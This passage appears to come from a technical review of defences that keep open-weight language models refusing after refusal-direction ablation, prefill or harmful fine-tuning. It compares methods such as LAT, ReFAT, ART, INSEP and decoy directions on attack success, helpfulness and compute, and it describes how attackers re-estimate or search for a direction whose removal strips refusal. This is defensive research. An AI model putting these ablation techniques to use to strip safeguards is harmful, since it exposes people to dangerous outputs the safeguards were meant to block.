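SEAM barely helps on two of the three sets, and TAR does better. These are again success rates for the best of many edits on each request, here 96. With a single edit chosen in advance using separate requests, ablation succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests for SEAM, compared with 6% and 30% for TAR.

TAR's exact figures are uncertain. For the full search on HarmBench, Kuo and colleagues report 33% in one place and 77% in another. In a separate BeaverTails test with a different judge, ablation succeeded on 83.0% of requests for TAR, far more than the 26% above, though the rate for the undefended model also rose, to 99.0%. Either way, TAR is more vulnerable to ablation than its resistance to prompts would suggest.

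That separate test also included fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Fine-tuning succeeded on 76.6% of requests for the undefended model, 73.4% for SEAM and 50.4% for TAR. This SEAM model hardly resisted fine-tuning, so its failure under ablation is weak evidence that resistance to fine-tuning doesn't carry over to ablation. Kuo and colleagues trained it on different data from the original, which may have weakened it. TAR is better evidence because it cut fine-tuning's success rate by about a third but ablation's by only about a sixth.

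TAR made models resistant to fine-tuning but also badly damaged them. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, the TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues found that the released TAR version of Llama-3-8B lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12 but scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In Che and colleagues' unlearning tests, only one of nine fine-tuning runs restored much knowledge to the TAR models, but those models often had trouble writing fluently.

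Training against ablation can likewise leave a model vulnerable to fine-tuning. Abliteration-resistant tuning lowered ablation's success rate from 99.0% to 65.0%, but fine-tuning still succeeded 76.8% of the time. Because a good score against one attack doesn't establish resistance to the other, testers need to run both on the same model with the same judge.

Ablation and harmful fine-tuning may also be stronger together. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, ablation badly damaged the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B, which limits what an attacker gains from ablating it. A short fine-tuning run might repair that damage, but none of these studies tested the combination.

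## Measuring the cost in helpfulness, capability and compute

A defence can make a model worse even when nobody attacks it. After latent adversarial training, one version of Yi-1.5-9B scored 1.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible mark. Its MMLU score was unchanged at 71.3%, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the problem.

### What each benchmark can miss

The table shows four results from *Decoy Direction Optimization*, before and after defence training and with no attack. Higher is better in every column.

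| Model and defence | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B, LAT | 71.3% → 71.3% | 7.92 → 1.00 | 98.0% → 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, LAT | 76.6% → 76.7% | 6.78 → 2.35 | 94.8% → 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, LAT | 73.4% → 73.4% | 8.35 → 8.40 | 80.4% → 51.2% |
| GLM-4-9B, ReFAT | 70.3% → 69.2% | 7.78 → 2.84 | 96.8% → 95.6% |

MMLU scores hardly change in any row. Testers often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, so the model never has to write a reply. Training can therefore ruin the model's replies while barely changing those probabilities.

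The other two benchmarks also have gaps. Gemma-2-9B came to refuse about half of the XSTest requests, but its MT-Bench score still rose slightly because MT-Bench asks ordinary questions that seldom sound risky. GLM-4-9B still complied with nearly all of the XSTest requests, but XSTest records only whether a model answers, and the MT-Bench score shows that GLM-4-9B's answers had become poor.

Counting refusals on MMLU questions isn't much help in measuring over-refusal either. Yu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B trained with CAT refused only 11 of 5,700 questions (0.2%), but the same training lowered its XSTest compliance from 92.4% to 83.6%.

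MMLU is still worth running because it can detect a loss of knowledge that MT-Bench and XSTest miss. RepBend lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 68.1% to 64.4%, while the model's MT-Bench score fell only from 7.89 to 7.69 and its XSTest compliance rose.

A tester needs to measure at least over-refusal, coherence, directness, conversation quality and knowledge. MT-Bench covers conversation quality and MMLU covers knowledge. For the other three, Brugere and colleagues show a judge model each request with its reply and ask whether the reply refuses, whether it is well-formed text, and whether it makes a genuine attempt to answer the request. They take the over-refusal score from XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

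Coherence and directness measure different kinds of damage. When asked how to write a controversial blog headline, one defended model in the benchmark asked what the user meant by "controversial", which is fluent but doesn't answer the question. Another model, asked about making a replica document for a prank, produced a heading, a document number and then near-repetitive text.

The judge makes mistakes too. Brugere and colleagues compared its labels with a search for stock refusal phrases, using about 500 harmful requests for each of two defences, abliteration-resistant tuning and their own INSEP, and checked every disagreement by hand. For abliteration-resistant tuning, 163 of the 180 disagreements were evasive replies that the phrase search had missed. For INSEP, 37 of the 54 were harmful answers that the judge had labelled as refusals. The example they print begins by offering a guide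 and then adds a warning about the law. If the judge also treats warnings on harmless requests as refusals, it will overstate over-refusal, so testers should read a sample of the replies.

### Two accounts of Llama-3-8B

The two papers that tested both LAT and ReFAT on Llama-3-8B broadly agree about knowledge and conversation, but not about over-refusal.

| Measure | Paper | Undefended | ReFAT | LAT |
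|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Yu and colleagues | 65.9% | 65.2% | 63.8% |
| MMLU | *Decoy Direction Optimization* | 68.1% | 67.2% | 67.8% |
| MT-Bench | Yu and colleagues | 7.24 | 6.98 | 6.54 |
| MT-Bench | *Decoy Direction Optimization* | 7.89 | 7.37 | 7.52 |
| XSTest compliance | Yu and colleagues | 97.2% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| XSTest compliance | *Decoy Direction Optimization* | 94.8% | 60.4% | 20.8% |

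Neither defence lowers MMLU scores by more than 2.1 points or MT-Bench scores by more than 0.7 in either paper. The absolute MT-Bench scores are not comparable across papers, because Yu and colleagues replaced the usual GPT-4 judge with Prometheus, an open model trained to grade answers.

The choice of XSTest prompts can explain only part of the disagreement. *Decoy Direction Optimization* used all 250 harmless requests in XSTest, and the LAT model complied with 52 of them (20.8%). Yu and colleagues trained on 150 XSTest examples and tested on 100 others. Even if all 52 requests were among those 100, the same model under the same judge would have scored at most 52% there, not 98.0%.

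Training on XSTest prompts could matter more for ReFAT. XSTest builds its requests around recurring patterns, such as a violent verb with an innocent technical meaning, so training on 150 of them prepares a model for the other 100. Yu and colleagues trained ReFAT this way, but the ReFAT model in the later paper may not have been. ReFAT doesn't always need this training, however. Brugere and colleagues list no XSTest examples in their ReFAT training data, and none of their eight versions refused more than 7.2% of the harmless requests.

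The way Yu and colleagues measured compliance is a more likely reason for the LAT gap. They don't explain how they turned the outputs of their three harm classifiers into a compliance rate. If they counted every "safe" reply as compliance, a model that refused everything would score close to 100%.

However, their other results suggest that the classifiers detected some refusals. R2D2, which trains against GCG's token strings, lowered XSTest compliance to 90.2% on Llama-3-8B and 80.0% on Mistral-7B. If the classifiers had counted refusals as compliance, a more cautious model should have scored higher. The classifiers may therefore miss only some refusals, or the two papers may have tested different LAT models, which their other measurements don't rule out either.

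Scoring both sets of replies with both judges would distinguish between these explanations, and a person could read all 100 replies in an afternoon. Until someone does one of these checks, neither 98.0% nor 20.8% is a reliable estimate of LAT's effect on Llama-3-8B, and developers should measure over-refusal on the exact model they plan to release.

### Collapses and mild cases

Results on other models show that the effects on helpfulness are uneven. The table gives the share of harmless requests refused by each version of the eight models that Brugere and colleagues tested, and the share of replies that directly addressed the question. The figures for LAT and ReFAT are averages over three training runs.

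| Model | Over-refusal, undefended | Over-refusal, LAT | Over-refusal, ReFAT | Directness, LAT | Directness, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.0% | 86.8% | 7.2% | 26.9% | 97.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4.3% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.9% | 41.3% | 5.9% | 75.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 83.3% | 98.8% |
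| OLMo-2-13B | 4.6% | 11.6% | 3.6% | 94.6% | 99.3% |
| Phi-4 | 10.3% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.8% | 80.7% | 99.0% |

LAT raises over-refusal on every model, by between less than one percentage point on Mistral-7B and about 81 on Llama-3.2-1B. Size alone doesn't explain this range, since OLMo-2-1B is about as small as Llama-3.2-1B but kept most of its usefulness. On the Qwen models, the larger loss is in directness, which a test that only counts refusals would not detect.

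The averages also hide differences between training runs. Brugere and colleagues report that LAT's over-refusal rate often approaches 100% on unlucky random seeds. An average of 41.3% on Gemma-2-2B could come from two runs near 12% and one near 100%. A developer could discard the bad run after a few dozen test prompts, but a paper based on a single training run could report either a good defence or a broken model.

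ReFAT seems to reduce usefulness very little by comparison, and it lowers over-refusal on five of the eight models. This may be a bad sign, because the same ReFAT models were, on average, more harmful than the undefended ones under ablation and after a forced opening. The training may have made them more willing to answer everything, in which case the small loss of usefulness would not make ReFAT a good defence.

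Yu and colleagues' own ReFAT models resisted attacks, so they are better evidence that the method can work with little loss of helpfulness or capability. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, MT-Bench fell by less than 0.1 and MMLU changed by less than one point. XSTest compliance on Mistral-7B fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, the same drop as after ordinary refusal training on the same data, so removing the refusal direction during training added no measurable over-refusal on that model.

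*Decoy Direction Optimization* found larger losses. ReFAT lowered MT-Bench scores on all six models tested, by 0.52 on Llama-3-8B, 0.66 to 1.32 on four others and 4.94 on GLM-4-9B. LAT had a milder effect on GLM-4-9B, lowering MT-Bench from 7.78 to 7.67 and XSTest compliance from 96.8% to 84.4%, but the LAT model resisted ablation poorly.

The most severe of these figures may be worse than a careful developer should expect, because the trained defences were only lightly tuned for each model. LAT's failure on Llama-3.2-1B likewise occurred with default settings that had not been tuned for that model.

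### Combining safety and usefulness in one score

To rank defences, Brugere and colleagues multiply a safety factor, a behaviour factor and a knowledge factor:

$$C=(1-H)\times\min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{undefended}}}\right)$$

$H$ is the mean harm score over five attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, LAT's harm scores are 0.109, 0.608, 0.192, 0.862 and 0.002, which average 0.355, so its safety factor, $1 - H$, is 0.645. Its weakest behaviour is directness, at 0.833. Its MMLU score is 0.775, compared with 0.782 for the original model, a ratio of 0.991. The composite is 0.645 × 0.833 × 0.991, or about 0.53.

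| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Mean harm | Weakest behaviour | MMLU kept | Composite | Composite with the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.504 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.47 | 0.145 |
| LAT | 0.355 | 0.833 | 0.991 | 0.53 | 0.114 |
| ReFAT | 0.696 | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.29 | 0.147 |

With the mean over attacks, LAT scores better than the undefended model and ReFAT does clearly worse. If $H$ is instead the harm from the most damaging attack, LAT scores below the undefended model and ReFAT is level with it. LAT scores lower here because it has lost some directness and still fails against one attack. An attacker can choose that attack, so the last column is the better guide for an open-weight release.

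Brugere and colleagues also report 0.517 for LAT on this model, which they get by computing a composite for each training run and then averaging. The 0.53 comes from averaging the measurements first. Suppose one run has coherence 1.0 and directness 0.6, and another has the reverse. Each run has a minimum of 0.6, but both averages are 0.8, so averaging first hides the weakness in each run. The difference is much larger on Gemma-2-2B, where LAT's runs vary so much that it scores 0.473 when the measurements are averaged first and 0.359 when the composite is computed for each run. A developer releases a single model, so the run-by-run calculation is more informative.

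The composite multiplies its component scores, which prevents a useless model from scoring well. The full composite was impractical to compute for a search over 100 versions of each defence, so Brugere and colleagues averaged six scores: safety under two attacks, non-refusal, coherence, directness and MMLU. A model that politely refused every request and kept an MMLU score of 0.78 would get (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0.78)/6 = 0.63 on that average, but 0 on the composite.

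The product also fixes the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Doubling the safety factor offsets halving the behaviour factor, whether the model tutors schoolchildren or can explain how to culture pathogens. Few developers would accept the same trade-off in both cases. To avoid weighing one measure against another, they could set a minimum for each before testing and compare only the models that meet every minimum.

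Taking the minimum of the three behaviours counts only the weakest one. If 20% of a model's replies are garbled and a different 20% are evasive, only 60% are good, but the minimum is 0.8. The rule may also exaggerate over-refusal, because it treats a refusal rate measured on requests chosen to provoke refusals as if it applied to everyday use.

The MMLU factor understates severe damage because it doesn't allow for guessing. LAT lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score from 46.7% to 30.9%, which is 66% of the original score. But guessing alone scores about 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell from 21.7 points to 5.9, or about 27% of the original margin. Subtracting 0.25 from both scores before dividing corrects this.

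The composite score measures harm on the attacked model and everything else on the model as released. This matches the defender's goal of a model that is useful until someone tampers with it. But the score gives full safety credit when an attack leaves the model incoherent, so it can't show whether the model refused or broke.

### Compute for training

Yu and colleagues count the forward and backward passes each method uses per weight update. LAT and CAT use 11 of each, ten to find the perturbation and one to update the weights. ReFAT uses an average of 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass. The extra half-pass comes from measuring the refusal direction once every four updates, which takes two forward passes to run 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts at a batch size of 32.

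LAT takes 22 passes in total and ReFAT takes 2.5, a ratio of 8.8, which Yu and colleagues round up to 10. Their counts for R2D2 are 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes, about 1,029 times ReFAT's total (2,572/2.5). They report this ratio as 1,700, but that is the ratio of forward passes alone (2,566/1.5).

Even the ratio of 8.8 depends on the settings. Gemma-7B uses a batch size of 8, so measuring the direction on 64 prompts takes eight passes, or two per update. That would bring ReFAT's total to four passes and reduce its advantage over CAT to a factor of 5.5, but the paper lists 2.5 passes for Gemma-7B too.

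The number of passes per LAT update also varies. Yu and colleagues downloaded their LAT model, so their figure of 22 doesn't come from their own training run. According to the settings Brugere and colleagues list, the public LAT code takes 16 steps to search for a perturbation, then updates the weights four times against it. That averages five forward and five backward passes per update, excluding benign examples, so LAT uses only about four times as much compute per update as ReFAT.

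The gap in measured time is smaller still. *Decoy Direction Optimization* reports about 15 hours for a LAT run on an A100 GPU and about 8 for ReFAT, a ratio of 1.9. A count of passes per update leaves out the number of updates, the length of the examples, and all work other than the passes themselves.

Either of two simple explanations would fit the hours. ReFAT may have run about 4.7 times as many updates as LAT. Or both may have run the same number, with a large fixed cost on top. If $F$ is the fixed cost in hours and $c$ is the time that each pass per update adds to the whole run, then

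$$F+22c=15,\qquad F+2.5c=8$$

which gives $c\approx0.36$ and $F\approx7.1$. In that case, nearly all of ReFAT's 8 hours would be overhead, such as loading data, saving checkpoints or running slow code, and better engineering could restore most of its advantage.

The 8 hours reported for ReFAT may include overhead. If the runs were about as long as those of Yu and colleagues, which took no more than about 320 updates, each update would have taken at least 90 seconds. An A100 should take several seconds to run one forward and backward pass over 32 examples of 512 tokens. The reported times may also be rough estimates, since the paper's cross-model comparison gives the same time for a given method on all five models.

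Tuning multiplies the compute these defences need. *Decoy Direction Optimization* claims that its own defence, which takes two minutes per run, uses up to 450 times less compute than the trained defences, but this figure is for single runs. The paper tried three to five configurations of LAT on each model in that comparison, or 45 to 75 hours, and 30 configurations of its own method, or one hour. With tuning included, its method uses 45 to 75 times less compute than LAT and 24 to 40 times less than ReFAT.

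Fifteen GPU-hours is very little compute for a company that has just trained a large model. It matters more to someone who wants to protect every fine-tuned copy on a hosting site, and to anyone using LAT on a new model, who should expect to train it several times because some runs collapse. Checking XSTest and a few dozen ordinary conversations after each run takes minutes, so it makes sense to do that first and run attacks only on the versions that pass.

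## Changing the training recipe after these failures

Later defences keep the aim of LAT and ReFAT but change the training recipe. Several train against a different edit, one lengthens the refusal, and others interfere with how the attacker measures the refusal direction. INSEP, which makes harmful and harmless activations overlap along that direction, has the best published scores, but its developers didn't test it against an attacker who searches directly for a direction that removes refusal.

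### Training against a different edit

DeepRefusal, the defence from *Beyond Surface Alignment*, is the closest to ReFAT but adds training on replies that begin harmfully. According to a survey by Brugere and colleagues, its developers tested it on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against ablation, prefill, GCG and CodeAttack, which disguises a harmful request as a code-completion task. The survey lists no test against the kind of attack that eventually broke ReFAT, which measures the refusal direction again after removing it.

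Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), from Kuo and colleagues, makes the inner adversary choose where to attack. Each training step works as follows:

1. Measure the refusal direction at every layer of the current model.
2. Make an edited copy of the model for each layer, with the direction removed at that layer only. Keep the copy that gives the harmful answers the highest probability.
3. Find the change in that copy's weights that would make the harmful answers less likely, and apply the same change to the unedited model.
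4. Train the unedited model on safe text so that it stays useful.

In step 3, ART minimises a term that is essentially $-\log \ell$, where $\ell$ is the edited copy's loss on the harmful answers. Raising $\ell$ from 2 to 4 lowers this term by 0.69, and lowering it by another 0.69 requires raising $\ell$ to 8. These diminishing returns make the term less likely to dominate training, a problem that CAT needed a cutoff to solve.

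Kuo and colleagues tested ART on Gemma-3-1B, alone and on top of the two fine-tuning defences SEAM and TAR. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) on BeaverTails.

| Other defence | Ablation, without ART | Ablation, with ART | Ablation and prefill, without ART | Ablation and prefill, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 49% | 96% | 67% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 76% | 68% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 66% | 56% |

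ART helps in every row, but about half or more of the requests still succeed. Against ablation alone, ART does best without another defence. Used alone, it also raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary Alpaca instructions from 0% to 11%.

The benchmark by Brugere and colleagues tested ART against a stronger attack, an automated search over weight edits. Under this attack, the mean harm score across eight models was 0.371 with ART, compared with 0.820 for the undefended models. ART's results vary greatly, though, and on Qwen3-14B the harm score under plain ablation was higher with ART (0.831) than without it (0.647).

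Undertraining may be part of the reason. Brugere and colleagues trained ART with a low-rank adapter and found that ART's published learning rate was too low for adapter training. They chose a higher rate for two models but kept the published one for the other six, including Qwen3-14B. ART's average in this benchmark therefore probably understates how well the method can work.

ART's low harm scores on small models also need checking. Brugere and colleagues followed up 163 evasive replies from Llama-3.2-1B by asking the model to continue or repeating the request. None of these conversations produced a harmful answer, and 159 produced the same evasive reply word for word. This suggests that the training damaged the model instead of teaching it to refuse. The loss in step 3 may contribute, because it penalises harmful answers without specifying what the model should write instead.

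LATPC (2025) lets the adversary change only selected dimensions of an activation, whereas LAT's adversary can change any of the thousands. A calibration step then corrects over-refusal while the model runs. This step is a poor fit for open weights because anyone running the model can leave it out, so a developer should measure LATPC's safety and over-refusal both with and without calibration. Brugere and colleagues did not include LATPC in their benchmark, so its results can't be compared with those of the other methods here.

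### Lengthening the refusal

A standard refusal states the decision in its first few words. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) instead train the model on extended refusals, which spread the refusal over many token positions. Suppressing the opening words should then be less likely to suppress the whole refusal.

The published test of extended refusals was fairly easy. According to the survey by Brugere and colleagues, it covered three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and one kind of ablation, with no competing defences or repeated training runs. Its only safety measure was refusal rate, which doesn't show how harmful the remaining answers were. Extended refusals would be easy to add to another defence, but they still need testing against prefill attacks and repeated ablation.

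### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

INSEP is meant to make the attacker's measurement uninformative. If harmful and harmless activations overlap along the refusal direction, removing that direction should change little. The model must still refuse harmful requests, so training has to make refusal depend on something other than that direction.

Brugere and colleagues measure the overlap with a separability score. Let $p$ be a prompt's component along the refusal direction, $U$ the harmful prompts and $S$ the harmless ones:

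$$d = \frac{\big(\operatorname{mean}_U p - \operatorname{mean}_S p\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}_U p + \operatorname{Var}_S p}$$

Suppose the components average 5 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, with a variance of 2 in each group. The score is $4^2/(2+2) = 4$. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8 with the same variances, the score falls to $0.4^2/4 = 0.04$. The model can't lower the score just by making its activations smaller, because halving them all would divide both the numerator and the denominator by four.

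However, the model could also lower the score by spreading each group out. If the averages stayed at 5 and 1 but the variances were 50, the score would be 0.16, yet the attacker could still measure a difference of 4. In training, the gap between the averages at layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B fell from 2.13 to 0.09 over 150 steps, and the typical spread within a group also rose from 0.39 to 1.33.

Each training step starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. An adversary selects the 64 from each group that are easiest to tell apart along a chosen axis, and the developer updates a low-rank adapter to make them harder to tell apart. Training therefore concentrates on whatever differences remain. Three other losses preserve behaviour by training the model on its own original refusals, its original answers to harmless requests, and refusals after an agreeable opening.

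After training, the refusal direction of Llama-3.2-1B no longer distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Originally, a random harmful prompt had a larger component along it than a random harmless prompt 99.7% of the time, but this fell to 48.8%, about chance. A direction that accounts for the spread of the activations could still separate the two groups almost perfectly, but removing it produced a harm score of only 0.036. The remaining difference seems to reflect what the prompts are about, and refusal doesn't appear to depend on it.

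Across all eight models, INSEP's mean harm scores were 0.080 under plain ablation, 0.081 under automated search and 0.036 under prefill. On half of the models, the strongest attack was one that removes several directions at once, which averaged 0.113. The results were weakest on Mistral-7B, where plain ablation still scored 0.318. The defended Phi-4 refused 21.7% of harmless requests in the over-refusal test, about twice as many as the original model.

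INSEP's effectiveness also depends on where the attacker measures the direction. The standard version trains only on activations at the last token of the prompt. When the attacker could search over layers and the last five tokens, the worst harm score on Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions reduced it to 0.133 without lowering the composite score, but took 500 steps instead of 150.

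### Making the attacker remove a decoy

*Decoy Direction Optimization* leaves most of the model alone and adds a misleading signal. The method overwrites or modifies a few neurons in the feed-forward networks. Each edited neuron reads the refusal component $a$ and writes to the residual stream along a decoy direction at right angles to refusal. The size of what it writes is

$$s\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)$$

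where $s$ and $\beta$ are adjustable constants and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Suppose both constants are 1 and the refusal component is 4 on a harmful prompt and 1 on a harmless one. The decoy signal is then 15.7 on the harmful prompt and 0.7 on the harmless one. The two prompts differ by 3 along the refusal direction and by 15 along the decoy, so the measured difference points mostly along the decoy. Its cosine similarity with the true refusal direction is only $3/\sqrt{3^2+15^2} \approx 0.20$.

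The paper proves a limit on this overlap for an attacker who removes the $k$ strongest directions in a fixed set of measurements:

$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\rho_R}{\sigma_k-\rho}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th strongest decoy, $\rho$ is the size of everything else in the measured difference, and $\rho_R$ is the part of that remainder that belongs to refusal. The bound requires that the decoys are at right angles to refusal and that $\sigma_k$ is larger than $\rho$. In the example, $\sigma_1=15$ and $\rho=\rho_R=3$, so the overlap is at most $3/(15-3)=0.25$, close to the actual overlap of 0.20.

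If an attacker removes more directions, the defence needs more decoys, which must share the available strength. A total strength of 15 spread evenly over four directions gives each $15/\sqrt{4}=7.5$, and the bound on overlap rises to $3/4.5 \approx 0.67$. With 16 directions, each has a strength of 3.75 and the bound is 4, which guarantees nothing because overlap can't exceed 1.

A small overlap protects refusal less than it may seem to, because removing the exact difference between two averages always makes them equal. In the example, the overlap is only 0.20, but ablation still changes the refusal component from 4 to about 0.8 for the harmful prompt and from 1 to about 0.8 for the harmless prompt, which removes the difference between them. This happens because the large decoy signal makes the ablation move the activation a long way.

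The protection may come from the refusal signal that later layers add. If a later layer adds a refusal signal of 3 with no matching decoy, ablating the same direction removes only about 0.1 of it. This would fit the paper's finding that decoys should be placed at or before the layers that control refusal. It also means the bound alone can't establish that a model will keep refusing.

The experiments are stronger evidence. On Llama-3-8B, decoys cut the success rate of a single ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. Random decoys reduced it only to 72.3%, so most of the benefit comes from optimising the decoys' directions. To do this, the defender repeatedly simulates an ablation and adjusts the decoys so that the model's output changes as little as possible. The method kept the success rate below 10% on all six model families in the main comparison.

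On Llama-3-8B, the training modestly lowered MMLU from 68.1% to 66.8%, MT-Bench from 7.89 to 7.38, and XSTest compliance from 94.8% to 91.6%. A further weight edit, which removes a direction associated with refusing harmless requests, raised compliance to 99.2%.

Stronger attackers did better. Automated search reached 18.0%, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model. Repeated re-estimation reached 65%, between the 60% for ReFAT and the 75% for Circuit Breakers. The two attacks were run on different versions of the decoy defence. Automated search attacked a version that reads the refusal component in one way, while repeated re-estimation attacked a version with eight groups of readers, designed to produce more varied decoys. The main results don't show how well either version withstands both attacks.

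An attacker could also look for the edited neurons and disable them. *Decoy Direction Optimization* tested this by ranking neurons on how closely they read from the attacker's measured direction. Because the decoys had corrupted that measurement, the edited neurons didn't stand out. Disabling the highest-ranked ones restored only part of the original vulnerability. The test assumes the attacker doesn't have the original, undefended weights.

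### Whether corrupting the estimate beats hardening refusal

Brugere and colleagues argue that defences such as ReFAT and ART leave the attacker's signal intact and only harden the behaviour that depends on it, and they expect better results from degrading the signal. Their benchmark supports this for INSEP, but not for every method that degrades the signal. The table gives composite scores averaged over eight models, or seven for AMRA.

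| Defence | Approach | Mean over attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Corrupts the estimate | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation Rerouting | Diverts harmful activations | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | Hardens refusal | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | Hardens refusal | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Undefended | None | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| AMRA | Corrupts the estimate | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP and AMRA both interfere with the attacker's measurement, but INSEP ranks first, while AMRA scores below the undefended models on average and often damages the model's replies. How a defence corrupts the measurement therefore matters at least as much as whether it does.

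Much of INSEP's lead also comes from ordinary training. Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B using INSEP without the separability loss and with random prompts instead of adversarially selected ones. The model still trained on the original model's own refusals and harmless answers, plus refusals after agreeable openings.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Composite | Harm, plain ablation | Harm, several directions | Harm, automated search |
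|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.471 | 0.801 | 0.197 | 0.847 |
| INSEP without separability | 0.692 | 0.430 | 0.448 | 0.381 |
| Full INSEP | 0.878 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The version without separability scores higher than ART (0.607) and LAT (0.517) on this model, and accounts for slightly more than half of INSEP's improvement over no defence. INSEP and ART also differ in their other losses and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of corrupting the estimate.

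The separability loss and the adversarial selection still have a large effect. Together they reduce harm under plain ablation from 0.430 to 0.052, and they reverse the increase in harm under the attack that removes several directions. This is the best direct evidence that corrupting the estimate helps, although it covers only one model.

Tuning doesn't seem to explain INSEP's whole lead either. In the search over 100 versions of each defence on Qwen2.5-7B, the best composites were 0.763 for Representation Rerouting, 0.743 for AMRA and 0.730 for ART, all below INSEP's 0.864 with default settings. The score used for tuning took less compute but left out plain ablation and automated search, so a more complete score might have narrowed the gap.

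The results in *Decoy Direction Optimization* are less favourable to the general claim. RepBend withstood automated search much better than decoys did, with an ASR of 1.3% compared with 18.0%. Its worst result under repeated re-estimation was also somewhat better, at 58% compared with 65%.

The paper's failed designs show that an attacker can often measure a corrupted direction again. Rotating the refusal direction still left an attack success rate (ASR) of 68%, because the rotated direction is still a single direction. Linear decoys left an ASR of 92%. The final design uses the squared response described above so that the decoy isn't a fixed multiple of the refusal signal, but it too eventually fails when the attacker repeats the measurement.

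INSEP hasn't been tested against that attack. Like ReFAT, it measures each new direction on the current model with no earlier removals active, whereas a repeated attack keeps them active. Its good result under automated search doesn't show whether it would withstand a repeated attack, because the search optimises the layers and strength of an edit but still takes its directions from differences between averages, which INSEP is designed to erase.

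An attacker could ignore averages and use gradients to find a direction whose removal makes harmful answers more likely. This attack would work if any single direction still controlled refusal, even if the averages were very similar. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who optimises directions on the defended model.

The attack prompts also gave INSEP some advantage because they came from AdvBench, BeaverTails, HarmBench and Alpaca, the datasets it trained on. As a check, Brugere and colleagues let the attacker measure a direction on CatQA, a separate set of harmful questions. Harm on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.033, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model. INSEP therefore doesn't seem to rely on the attacker using familiar prompts, at least on that small model.

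Corrupting the estimate is therefore a good way to stop attackers who use average differences, including the common automated tools. The evidence doesn't show that it works better than hardening refusal when an attacker optimises the edit directly. It also doesn't protect against harmful fine-tuning. After 100 steps on Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP had a harm score of 0.717, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.727.

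### What to train now

INSEP is the most reasonable starting point for a developer who can retrain a model and mainly wants to resist ablation. It has the best results across many models, usually preserves helpfulness, and needs only a short training run. The version that covers the last five token positions is preferable because an attacker can easily try all five.

The ordinary losses deserve as much care as the separability loss. When Brugere and colleagues left out the training on harmless answers, the composite fell from 0.878 to 0.486 and varied widely between runs. Leaving out the training on agreeable openings lowered the composite to 0.774 and raised harm under plain ablation from 0.052 to 0.270, so that training seems to help against more than prefill attacks.

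Someone who can't retrain every model could use decoys instead. A hosting site, for example, could add them to a fine-tuned model in minutes. It would have to publish only the protected version, and the decoys probably wouldn't stop a patient attacker.

Adding decoys to an INSEP model may not help much. The decoy neurons rely on the refusal component being larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but INSEP removes that difference, so the neurons would respond about equally to both groups. ReFAT is also a doubtful addition, because removing the measured direction changes little once the groups overlap, and the model would learn little from training with that direction removed.

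LAT may combine better with INSEP. Its gradient search doesn't depend on average differences, so it could find directions that INSEP leaves exposed. LAT also had even lower harm scores under prefill. A developer could alternate INSEP and LAT updates, starting with a small perturbation limit because LAT can cause severe over-refusal. Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP only on its own, so this combination is a hypothesis and could perform worse than INSEP alone.

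Resisting fine-tuning as well requires an additional method, such as TAR. Kuo and colleagues combined TAR with ART on Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning then succeeded on 43.0% of requests and ablation on 67.0%, compared with 50.4% and 83.0% for TAR alone. Both rates are still high, and TAR can severely reduce the model's general ability. Replacing ART with INSEP might improve resistance to ablation, but TAR's training could also undo the overlap that INSEP creates. A developer should therefore measure the separability score again after adding TAR, before running a full set of attacks.

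Once a trained model passes basic helpfulness checks, testers should first attack it with repeated re-estimation of the refusal direction. This attack is quick, it broke every defence in the published eight-round test, and INSEP has no published result against it. Testers should measure the direction at several token positions and continue beyond eight rounds if harm is still rising.

The tester should next run a gradient search for the most damaging direction, because it directly tests the assumption behind INSEP. If the model survives both, the tester can combine the best edit with an agreeable opening, and then with a short run of harmful fine-tuning. A failure at any stage is a reason to change the recipe before spending more time on the full benchmark.
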